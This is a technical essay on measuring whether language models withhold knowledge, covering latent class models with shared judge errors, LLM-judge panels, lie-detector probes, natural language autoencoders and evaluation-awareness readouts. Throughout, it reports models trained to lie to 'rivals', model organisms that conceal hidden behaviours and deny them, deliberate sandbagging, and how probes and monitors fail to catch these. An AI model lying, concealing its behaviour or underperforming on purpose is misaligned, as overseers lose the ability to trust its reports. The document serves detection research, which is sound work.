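Yan and Tourangeau's better evidence about motive is the difference between women who answered consistently and those who did not. Among women who reported an abortion at least once, those with no religion had less than half the odds of leaving it out in one of the two parts, after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. Women with traditional attitudes to sex were more likely to leave it out. Neither religion nor attitudes to sex predicted who left out a miscarriage.

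## When the judges share errors or their error rates change

Yan and Tourangeau's model missed the women who denied an abortion twice because it assumed the two denials were independent. Most latent class estimates depend on a similar assumption, and it often fails. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021) give some reasons in *Latent Class Analysis*, using the example of tests for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Another illness that puts blood in the urine can cause false positives on several tests at once, and several tests can easily miss a light infection. Tests may also share errors because the same nurse administers them.

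A model's report and a readout of its activations can also share errors, since both may miss a faint suspicion. Two readouts can share a weakness that the report doesn't have. Depending on which judges share them, these errors can hide a group of cases where the model withholds knowledge, or make such a group appear when there is none.

### Hiding and imitating a withheld group

In the earlier example with 20% withholding, the model withheld S in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the readout detected it in 90 of these. Suppose instead that the readout flags only 10 of these 100 cases, which is no better than its false-positive rate.

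| | Both show S | Only the report | Only the readout | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S in 500 cases, 100 withheld, readout fails on those | 329 | 81 | 91 | 499 |
| S in 400 cases, symmetric noise of 10% | 330 | 90 | 90 | 490 |

The two tables are too similar to tell apart with 1,000 cases. The 100 withheld cases look like cases in which S was never present.

False alarms that two readouts share have the opposite effect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 audits use scenarios so dramatic that each readout flags them 90% of the time. The model suspects nothing in these 50, so none of its reports mentions a test. In the other 950 audits, S is present in 500, and every judge is right 90% of the time. The 50 dramatic audits have the same verdict probabilities as a group in which the model withholds S, where the reports never show S and the readouts usually do. An evaluator could interpret them as either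 false alarms or withholding.

| | Read as withheld cases | Read as shared false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| S present in | 55% of cases | 50% of cases |
| Withheld share (c) | 9% | 0 |
| S-present cases in which a report shows S | 82% | 90% |
| Each readout's false-positive rate | 10% | 18% |

Both interpretations fit the data equally well, and a million audits or ten more readouts with the same weakness would not change that.

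### An extra class or correlated noise

Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that a latent class model's estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can all be biased if the model misdescribes how the tests' errors depend on each other. With few tests, comparing how well different models fit may not reveal which one is wrong.

Koukounari and colleagues describe two common ways to model the dependence. A random-effects model gives each case a hidden number, such as the severity of an infection, that shifts all the test results together. A finite mixture model adds groups of cases that every test classifies correctly. A variant of this second model has a withheld class, in which every report is wrong. Earlier simulation studies that they review found that the two forms of dependence are typically very difficult to distinguish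 with ten or fewer tests.

Suppose one model withholds S in 20% of the cases where S is present and reports it 90% of the time in the rest. A second model never withholds S, but some cases are harder than others, so its chance of reporting S varies from case to case. If that chance follows a beta distribution with a mean of 72%, and reports on the same case have a correlation of 0.64, then two reports per case have the same distribution for both models, and at least three are needed to tell the models apart.

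| Reports that show S, out of three | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% withheld | 20.1% | 2.2% | 19.4% | 58.3% |
| Nothing withheld, difficulty varies | 17.5% | 9.8% | 11.8% | 60.9% |

These percentages are for cases where S is present. An evaluator who knew which cases those were could tell the two models apart with a few hundred of them. But when S is absent and each report has a 10% false-positive rate, exactly one of the three reports will show S in 24% of cases. A fitting procedure can therefore account for much of the difference between the models by adjusting the false-positive rates and the prevalence.

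An improved fit from adding a class is therefore weak evidence of withholding, and an evaluator should also report estimates that allow for correlated noise. Choosing between the models requires evidence beyond the verdicts, such as true labels for some of the cases. According to a summary from the US medical research agency NIH, Albert and Dodd later found that labelling even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence between errors. Koukounari and colleagues concluded that such labels are necessary when the disease is rare, because the models then fit poorly.

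### Estimating the dependence

Without labels, an evaluator can try to estimate the dependence along with everything else. The latent trait model is a random-effects model in which judge j shows S with probability

Φ(m_j + k_j u)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, u is a hidden number that varies from case to case, m_j sets judge j's overall rate, and k_j measures how strongly u affects that judge. m_j and k_j can differ between S-present and S-absent cases. The multivariate probit model instead gives each judge a hidden continuous score, and the judge answers yes when that score is above zero. It estimates a separate correlation for each pair of scores.

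The latent trait model is simpler but restrictive, because one hidden number has to explain all the correlations. Suppose the scores of two reports correlate at 0.65, the scores of two readouts also correlate at 0.65, and each report correlates with each readout at only 0.10. The model requires the product of the two correlations within the pairs to equal the product of two correlations across them. Here the products are 0.42 and 0.01, so no choice of k_j can fit this quite plausible pattern.

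In their 2025 simulation study, Cerullo and colleagues tried both models on simulated data from five medical tests, with a disease prevalence of 20%. The multivariate probit model performed best overall. The latent trait model was acceptable when the data came from a latent trait model. It failed when the correlations varied widely (from 0.10 to 0.65 among diseased people), sometimes doing worse than a model that assumed independence. The independence model did badly for most kinds of dependence. When the tests were highly sensitive, estimating the correlations accurately mattered less, presumably because there were fewer errors to share.

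The more flexible model needs a lot of information. Five judges give 31 free frequencies. The basic two-class model has 11 parameters, and a separate correlation for each of the ten pairs in both classes adds 20 more, so no frequencies are left to test the fit. Cerullo and colleagues also gave the models some prior information about the accuracy of one test. An evaluator looking for withheld knowledge may not know any judge's accuracy even roughly.

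Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, assume that judges' errors are independent only among items with similar observed features, such as the difficulty or wording of a text. Their method needs at least three judges, and with more, researchers can test the assumption. It works if the features capture whatever causes the shared errors. It would not help if a refusal changed the activations in a way that disrupted every readout but could not be detected from the prompt.

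### Reporting a range of values

An evaluator who does not know how the judges' errors are related can report the range of prevalences that fit the data. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* proves that, with no other information, this range runs from 0 to 100%, because the judges might produce the same pattern of verdicts whether S is present or absent.

Knowing one judge's accuracy makes the range much narrower. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives the narrowest possible bounds on a second judge's accuracy without restricting how the two judges' errors are related. The method can be applied to the original table for 20% withholding, where both the report and the readout showed S in 329 cases, only the report did in 81, only the readout did in 171, and neither did in 419.

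Suppose we know from labelled cases that the readout is right 90% of the time, whether S is present or absent. It showed S in 500 of the 1,000 cases, so S must be present in 500 cases. The readout detected 450 of these, missed 50, and gave 50 false alarms.

- The report does best if all 329 shared yeses are real and 50 of its 81 lone yeses are the cases that the readout missed. It then shows S in 379 of the 500 cases, or 76%.
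- It does worst if the readout's 50 false alarms are all among the shared yeses and none of the report's lone yeses is real. It then shows S in 279 cases, or 56%.

Assuming conditional independence gave a single estimate of 72%. If the report would show S 90% of the time without withholding, the withheld share is between 16% (1 − 0.758/0.9) and 38% (1 − 0.558/0.9). This range excludes zero, so shared errors alone could not explain the missing reports. The conclusion still depends on the two outside figures of 90%, but not on conditional independence.

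Obradović also considers judges with a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when one errs, the other makes the same error at least half the time. The report can then have caught at most 25 of the cases that the readout missed, and at least 25 of the cases where both said yes must be false alarms. The report's maximum falls to 329 cases, or 66%, and the minimum withheld share rises to 27%. Assuming shared errors raises the estimate here because some of the judges' apparent successes now count as false alarms.

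Such ranges can be useful. A study comparing a rapid COVID-19 test with a laboratory test found an apparent false-negative rate of 15.4%. Assuming that the laboratory test detected 90% of infections and had no false positives, Obradović estimated that the true rate was between 20% and 23.9%.

### Nine language models, about two independent votes

Many of these methods need more judges, and other language models are an obvious choice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how much independent evidence such models provide. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

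Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, all nine should have been wrong on fewer than one pair in 1,000. They were all wrong on 51, or 5.1%. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The formula for the value of repeated answers also applies to different judges, and gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

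When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. Combining the answers with a Dawid-Skene model lowered the panel's accuracy to 70.7%, probably because its estimates of the models' error rates were inaccurate. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

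Many of the pairs were ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved. This result is discouraging for methods that condition on difficulty, although Egami and Shin's method can use much richer descriptions of a text.

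Newer models are more accurate but share more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The models were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent votes. Errors by leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those by small open models. A mixed panel of 11 models was worth 3.8 independent votes, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%). Using a different kind of automated judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built to make decisions.

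A language model that grades transcripts is a particularly poor third judge for detecting withheld knowledge, because it reads the same text from which the knowledge is missing. Adding it can even make a good readout look bad. Suppose S is present in half of all cases, and the report, the readout and the grader are each wrong 10% of the time. Let J be a judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, which is 0.8 for all three. If their errors are independent, the covariance between the verdicts of any two judges is

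θ(1 − θ) × J × J = 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16

A three-judge latent class model works backwards from these covariances. If c_AB is the covariance between the report and the readout, c_BG that between the readout and the grader, and c_AG that between the report and the grader, the estimate for the readout is

J_B² = c_AB × c_BG / [θ(1 − θ) × c_AG]

Suppose the grader shares some of the report's errors, which raises c_AG from 0.16 to 0.20. The error correlation is then 0.44, which is ordinary for language models. The estimate of J_B² falls to 0.16 × 0.16 / (0.25 × 0.20) = 0.51, so J_B is 0.72 and the readout's estimated error rate is 14%. The same calculation gives estimated error rates of only 5% for the report and the grader. The evaluator would conclude that the readout was the least reliable judge and dismiss many of the cases that only the readout had flagged.

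With only three judges, the fit would not reveal the mistake. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives formulas for the three-test case and warns that they "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

### Correcting a raw rate

If an evaluator knows a judge's error rates, one judge is enough to estimate how common S is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. A readout's yes-rate combines its detections and its false alarms:

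y_B = θb + (1 − θ)f_B

Solving for θ gives

θ = (y_B − f_B) / (b − f_B)

For a readout with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a raw yes-rate of 14% corrects to (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 5%, so the raw rate was nearly three times too high. When the state is common, errors can instead bias the rate downwards. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates a model's accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and understates it if the figure is above.

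Uncertainty about the error rates carries over to the corrected estimate. If f_B is estimated from 100 labelled cases without S, its standard error is three percentage points. That alone makes the estimate of 5% uncertain by about seven points either way, so S might be entirely absent. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their confidence intervals. They also suggest labelling a small pilot sample before choosing how many cases of each kind to label. When S is rare, most of the labels should go to cases without S, since errors in f_B affect the result far more than errors in b.

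### Error rates from another model

Lee and colleagues note that the correction can remain unbiased when the labelled cases differ from the test cases. This holds if only the prevalence of S changes, because b and f_B are already conditional on whether S is present, but not if b or f_B also changes.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, a conference paper released in November 2026, calculate the resulting bias. They study language models that grade whether an AI agent succeeded at a task, but the algebra also applies to a readout. Let b* and f_B* be its error properties in the new setting. With plenty of data, the corrected estimate is wrong by

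[θ(b* − b) + (1 − θ)(f_B* − f_B)] / (b − f_B)

Suppose S is present in 5% of cases and the readout's false-positive rate rises from 10% to 15% in the new setting. The bias is 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.80, or about six points, so the evaluator reports 11% instead of 5%. If two models' true rates of S differ by less than their biases do, the corrected estimates can rank the models in the wrong order.

A grader's error rates can differ between agents even when the agent's identity is hidden from the grader, because agents behave differently and some behaviour is harder to grade. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents in which three graders recognised 84% to 88% of successes on the shortest runs, but only 18% to 48% on the longest. In their own simulation of four agents, the standard correction used the exact average error rates, yet it was wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points and never produced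 the right ranking in 250 attempts. Taking a majority vote over repeated gradings can make the bias larger or smaller. The main results come from simulations, so they show that the problem can be severe but don't establish how severe it usually is.

Their protocol replaces borrowed error rates with a random audit of the cases under study:

1. Define the set of tasks that the result is supposed to describe.
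2. Have people label a random pilot sample, using known selection probabilities.
3. Check whether the labels cover the kinds of case that matter and whether the grader is informative on them.
4. Label a second random sample, concentrating on cases where the outcome is most uncertain.
5. Report intervals for each agent and the range of ranks they support. If there is no audit and the labels don't cover the target cases, report only the range of possible values.

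The audit corrects the grader's total directly. Suppose a readout flags 140 of 1,000 cases, with 95 false alarms and five misses. A random audit of one case in ten would on average find 9.5 false alarms and half a miss. Each error found stands for ten, so the corrected total is 140 − 95 + 5 = 50. This calculation works even if the readout's error rates differ from those in other settings. In the paper's simulations, such audits kept the average bias below 0.3 percentage points.

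The difficulty with withheld knowledge is step 2. People can check whether an agent completed a task, but they usually cannot label what a model represented and left unsaid. Researchers have such labels for model organisms, and the bias formula applies if they measure a detector's error rates there and use them for an ordinary model. Ameur and colleagues also show that if 20% of the target cases resemble nothing in the labelled set, and nothing else is known about them, the possible values of θ span 20 percentage points.

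Even that range may be too optimistic for a readout. It assumes that a judge's error rates depend only on the visible transcript and the true outcome. This is reasonable for a grader that reads only text, but a probe reads activations, which can be quite different in two models that write identical transcripts. A probe trained on one model may therefore work poorly on the other.

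## Whether the internal readout measures what the model represents

Borrowed error rates can be wrong, but it would be worse if the readout tracked something other than S, such as the answer the prompt calls for. The difference shows up only when the model has a reason to say something false, and those are the cases an evaluator cares about.

### Truth and the prescribed answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* demonstrates this with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the meanings of the letters change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter is coming.

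| | Ally, bit is 1 | Ally, bit is 0 | Rival, bit is 1 | Rival, bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two rows are identical for allies, so a probe trained only on ally trials gets the same labels, and ends up the same probe, whether its designer wants it to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. The study calls this perfect aliasing. For rivals, the rows are opposites. Reversing the labels turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x, so on rival trials the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to one, whatever the model does.

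In the main experiment, Gemma 2 9B earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 points for lying to a rival, and lost points for doing the reverse. After training, it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe fitted only on ally trials had an AUROC for the truth of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. This is a nearly perfect ranking in reverse, as one would expect if the probe was tracking the prescribed answer or the model's own answer, which were the same here. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them, though an evaluator who had only the first probe's score might conclude that training had erased it.

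With a readout like this, the agreement table can make a withholding model look candid. At a suitable cut-off, the ally-fitted probe would agree with the model's false answer on nearly every rival trial.

Aliasing doesn't determine how a probe will behave on rival trials. In two other runs, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, which is false about half the time. Their probes, fitted on ally trials, scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on rival trials. When Llama was trained with a different step size and batch size, it learned to lie to rivals every time, and the score fell to 0.056. Good results on ally trials are therefore very weak evidence of how a probe will behave when the model lies.

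The comparison between the two probes is somewhat uneven. The mixed-fitted probe had about 700 training examples, twice as many as the ally-fitted one. They included labelled rival trials, which an evaluator wouldn't have for a model that nobody has caught lying. The prompt also states the bit, and the mixed-fitted probe could read it by layer 4, so it may have found only a copy of the prompt. In a harder version, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only later, which looks more like something the model had computed. But no model learned to lie reliably in that version, so it couldn't reproduce the main result. All the answers were also single tokens, whereas evaluators usually have to judge long replies.

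Probes trained on contrasting instructions, like the one Casademunt and colleagues used, have a similar weakness, because they may detect the instruction instead of the falsehood. *The Truth Was Never Gone* includes a control in which the model's replies gave no value for the bit and so contained no lie, and probes still separated the two instructions.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Evaluators who compare several models or prompts often fit a new probe for each one. The study did this with 14 versions of a system prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, without changing the model's weights. It also tested a frozen probe, which was trained on one reference prompt and then left unchanged. On rival trials, the frozen probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.875 to 1.000 across the 14 versions, while the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. From the refitted probes alone, the model would have seemed to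 stop representing the truth under some wordings. For one version, both probes were right on every held-out ally trial, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

Differences in how often the model lied don't explain the range. In two versions it lied to rivals at almost the same rate (80.3% and 80.5%), but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. The study also cites an analysis of about 2,000 probes in which the choice of training prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC.

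Freezing the probe isn't always better, because a frozen probe can miss information that the model represents differently once the task changes. The study applied mixed-fitted probes from the game where the bit was stated, unchanged, to the version where the model had to work the bit out. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. But a refitted probe can learn a different target, so the study recommends reporting both results before concluding that a representation has changed.

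### Lie detectors on trained lies

The UK AI Security Institute has tested more varied detectors on more varied lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, began with 31 open-weight models of 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They prompted each model to lie about trivia questions that it answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and compared four detectors:

- a language model that reads the transcript, including the reasoning, and judges whether the model lied;
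- the Apollo probe, which learns from facts that follow honest or deceptive instructions, and averages its score over the whole answer;
- the Did-You-Lie probe, which asks the model whether it has just lied and reads the activations at its yes or no;
- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model prefers each answer.

All four tended to work better on more capable models. Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some treat the user as a woman or a man but deny knowing the user's gender, some deliberately fail maths questions in English, and others invent citations or promote themselves. All 13 discuss the hidden behaviour in their reasoning but deny it in their answers.

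The table gives medians for the three detectors that do not read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
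| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Part of the Apollo probe's fall may come from its cut-off. Cooney and colleagues set the cut-offs so that about 1% of replies to ordinary requests would count as lies. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best cut-off, but only 0.54 at one that flags 1% of honest answers. The probe still ranks many trained lies above honest answers, but an evaluator would need labelled examples of those lies to find the better cut-off. Even then, about a third of the verdicts would be wrong.

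To test whether training had caused the failures, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the secret about the user's gender in its system prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were already at chance, so they fail on this kind of lie even without training. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later decline.

Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the results for the 2025 Apollo probe, which had a reported hit rate of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The probe scores a whole answer by averaging over its tokens, so the cut-off should come from the averages for honest answers. The released code instead used the 99th percentile of the pooled scores of individual tokens. With the correct calculation, the hit rate on a role-playing dataset falls from 96% to 73.2%. The original cut-off evidently allowed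 a false-positive rate above 1%.

How much these failures matter depends on what the detector is for. Under what Cooney and colleagues call the weak hope, which they consider plausible, a detector is one auditing tool among many and can be useful even if it detects something that merely tends to accompany lying. Under the strong hope, which they consider well out of reach, it supports claims such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has goal G". A readout meant to show what a model represents, even when the model denies it, must come close to meeting the strong hope.

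### Checking what a model believes

The judge that read the reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the choice of test cases favoured it. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes otherwise, so they discarded transcripts whose reasoning gave no clear sign of the belief. More generally, showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already means detecting a lie, so a test set can contain only lies that some method has detected, and detectors may do worse on other lies.

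The models might also just be repeating reasoning they learned from the training transcripts. To test this, the researchers set tasks that depend on the belief without asking about it. For instance, a model that takes the user for a woman should translate "I went to the bakery" into French with *allée* instead of *allé*. The gender models followed their trained belief in 60% of such cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. Cywiński and colleagues' Gemma model, which had learned to treat users as female, still assumed a male user 23% of the time, so even that unusually clear secret was not entirely stable.

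Other test sets are probably less reliable. Cooney and colleagues examined seven earlier families of model organisms and, in most of them, found only limited evidence that the models believed what they were supposedly concealing. Several of these families used Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when answering questions about itself. Before any special training, it answered yes to 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives it does not have.

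Labels can be wrong even on factual questions. One dataset marks an answer as a lie if it is incorrect according to the answer key but the model answers correctly when the same question looks harmless. When Cooney and colleagues had another language model check the key, that model disagreed with it in 34% of the cases marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. If the key is wrong, a sincere and correct answer can count as a lie, and a perfect detector would be scored as missing it.

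Role-play creates a further problem because a prompt can change what a model believes instead of making it lie. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario in which it guarded a secret facility and the president asked about a breach. It lied, but it also wrote stage directions such as "My voice is steady and firm", as if it were writing fiction. When told to stop role-playing, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini again. But when a system prompt stated that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues think the plain statement changed the model's belief about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere, and it would be a mistake to label that claim as a lie in a probe's training data.

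They also describe a case in which a model was deliberately unhelpful but did not hide it. A user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, claimed to be building a biological weapon, and demanded a single-letter answer. The model often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan. A dataset that recorded only the letter would have counted this as deception.

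We can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we know roughly what it wants. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and changing the prompt may alter either. A model's lies may not even share an internal state that a probe could find. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each one by searching through possible moves, without any internal feature that represents a discovered attack. If a model's lies are similar, a probe that detects some of them won't necessarily detect others.

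### Knowledge that a probe can rank and a model cannot

A readout can accurately measure what the model represents and still show more knowledge than the model's answers do, even if the model isn't withholding anything. *Inside-Out* formally defines this gap. For a given question, the study pairs every correct answer with every plausible wrong one. Knowledge under a given scorer, K, is the share of those pairs in which the scorer gives the correct answer the higher score. External scorers can use only the probabilities that the model assigns to words, while internal scorers can use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal scorer has a higher average K than every external one, by a statistically significant margin.

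One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its designation with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B's list of candidates contained two correct answers (Volvo and Volvo Buses) and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Scorer | Pairs in the right order | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
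| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 8 of 8 | 1 |

Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best external scorer's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

A misplaced cut-off can't explain this result, because K depends only on the order of the scores. That makes the result better evidence of unexpressed knowledge than the case of the small model that answered YES to every logic question. However, the definition requires the probe to beat every possible external scorer, and the study tested only three. The probe was also trained on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions of the same four types, while the external scorers had no training. It may therefore have learned something about what correct answers to these types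 of question look like.

Villuri and colleagues, who cite the 40% figure, give another reason for caution. When models generated their own answers, a classifier that used ten features of the visible text matched or beat probes on new data. In their logic task, where the text was less informative, the probe's AUROC exceeded that of the model's own preference for YES or NO by 0.076 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.008 in one with 8 billion. They call a verdict "concealed" when a probe can read it but the YES or NO preference carries almost no information about it. The term describes where the information is lost and doesn't imply a motive.

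Even if a model holds knowledge that its answers lack, an evaluator who wants to show withholding needs evidence that the model would have reported the knowledge if it had no reason to keep it back. A probe can only show that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not be using it. In the ally and rival game, the researcher tested whether the model used what each probe read by adding the probe's direction to the activations of a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals. When the bit was 1, adding the ally-fitted direction moved the share of truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93%, depending on how much of it the researcher added. Adding the mixed-fitted direction moved the share only between 37% and 52%, although that probe was better at reading the truth.

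A model may also be unable to put what it represents into words. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to estimate the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. Qwen saw either the text itself or an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations from a few points in the text. It did better with the descriptions under almost all of 32 phrasings. Qwen has no obvious reason to hide when someone wrote a book, so the gap probably reflects a lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the text alone than Qwen did.

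### What an autoencoder's training rewards

Natural language autoencoders avoid the problem of aliased labels, because their main training uses no labels. It only reduces the average squared distance between an activation and the reconstructor's estimate of it from the verbalizer's description. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

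Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both halves on summaries that another Claude model had written, which brought this fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4. Training on reconstruction then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high reconstruction score doesn't mean the description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the score tests whether a description is enough to identify the activation, and even a false description can be enough. Suppose the verbalizer named a particular king whenever a text was about Korean court history. The reconstructor could learn that the name stood for that topic, and it would then reconstruct the activation well even when the text never mentioned the king.

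Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced the score, so the two halves were probably not relying on a hidden code. Deleting true claims about the text damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then chose the new rhyme about half the time, so at least some of what the descriptions contain affects what the model does.

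Better reconstruction may not make the descriptions more useful to an auditor. Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders for 500 steps, and results on all their tests improved over the first 100. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and the methods the model used for maths problems.

They reduced false statements by having a language model reward claims it could confirm from the text and penalise those it could refute. This worked when they added it for the last 50 steps, but using it for a whole training run made the descriptions vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead modelled the range of activations compatible with a description, and trained the verbalizer to write descriptions under which the real activation was likely.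 This slowed the growth of invented details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) sets a stricter standard that each claim must be true of the activation and grounded in it.

Autoencoders may be especially poor at showing why a model gave a particular answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the error, and asked a judge to infer this from the autoencoder's description. Performance did not improve with longer training or a better design. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under a different prompt. An evaluator faces the same kind of question when trying to tell whether a model would have shared what it knew if it had no reason to withhold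 it.

### Ordinary traffic as a control

If users are almost never testing the model in ordinary conversations, most readouts that indicate test awareness there are false alarms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to check their measurements of Claude Opus 4.6. They took the readout's descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's response in each transcript, and counted the transcript as positive if any description indicated awareness of a test. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and less than 1% on claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on.

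The control matters because each transcript has 50 descriptions, and a false alarm on any one of them makes the transcript positive. If each description had a 0.6% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, 26% of transcripts would be positive even if the model never suspected anything. A 1% rate of positive transcripts corresponds to only 0.02% per description. False alarms at the rate found in ordinary conversation are therefore far too rare to produce the result on the coding problems.

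A closer comparison comes from Anthropic's own coding sessions, where two of 50 transcripts were positive. Both were about designing evaluations, so the readout had probably picked up the topic. The researchers treat this 4% as a rough noise floor, though two in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. If the false-positive rate on the benchmark is also 4%, the correction for a raw rate gives

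θ = (0.26 − 0.04) / (b − 0.04)

which is 23% if the readout catches every case and 48% if it catches half. The real sensitivity is unknown, but it may be low. In the blackmail test, the readout found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. Even descriptions of tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion did not mention it.

The researchers also added or subtracted an "evaluation awareness" direction in the model's activations. The readout's rate rose or fell as they expected on all six evaluations. However, they had derived this direction by comparing a prompt that announced a test with one that did not, so the readout may have responded to a trace of that announcement, whether or not the model's belief had changed. They conclude that the measure is suitable for comparing conditions, but not for estimating how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

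The control also leaves an ambiguity like the one in the ally and rival game. One description that counted as awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model could recognise the format of a familiar benchmark without concluding that someone is testing it. Benchmark problems have this format and ordinary conversations rarely do, so either kind of recognition could explain the difference between 26% and 1%. A better control would use real requests from developers in the same format as the benchmark. If the readout flagged those just as often, it would be detecting the format.

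## Scores below chance and improbable patterns of failure

The coding benchmark didn't establish whether the readout had detected a suspicion or just a familiar format. Sometimes a model's answers alone can provide evidence of withheld knowledge, because some patterns of failure are very unlikely for anyone who doesn't know the answers. Forensic psychologists have long used this to catch people who fake an impairment. AI researchers have begun trying to use it to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model.

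### What a score below chance requires

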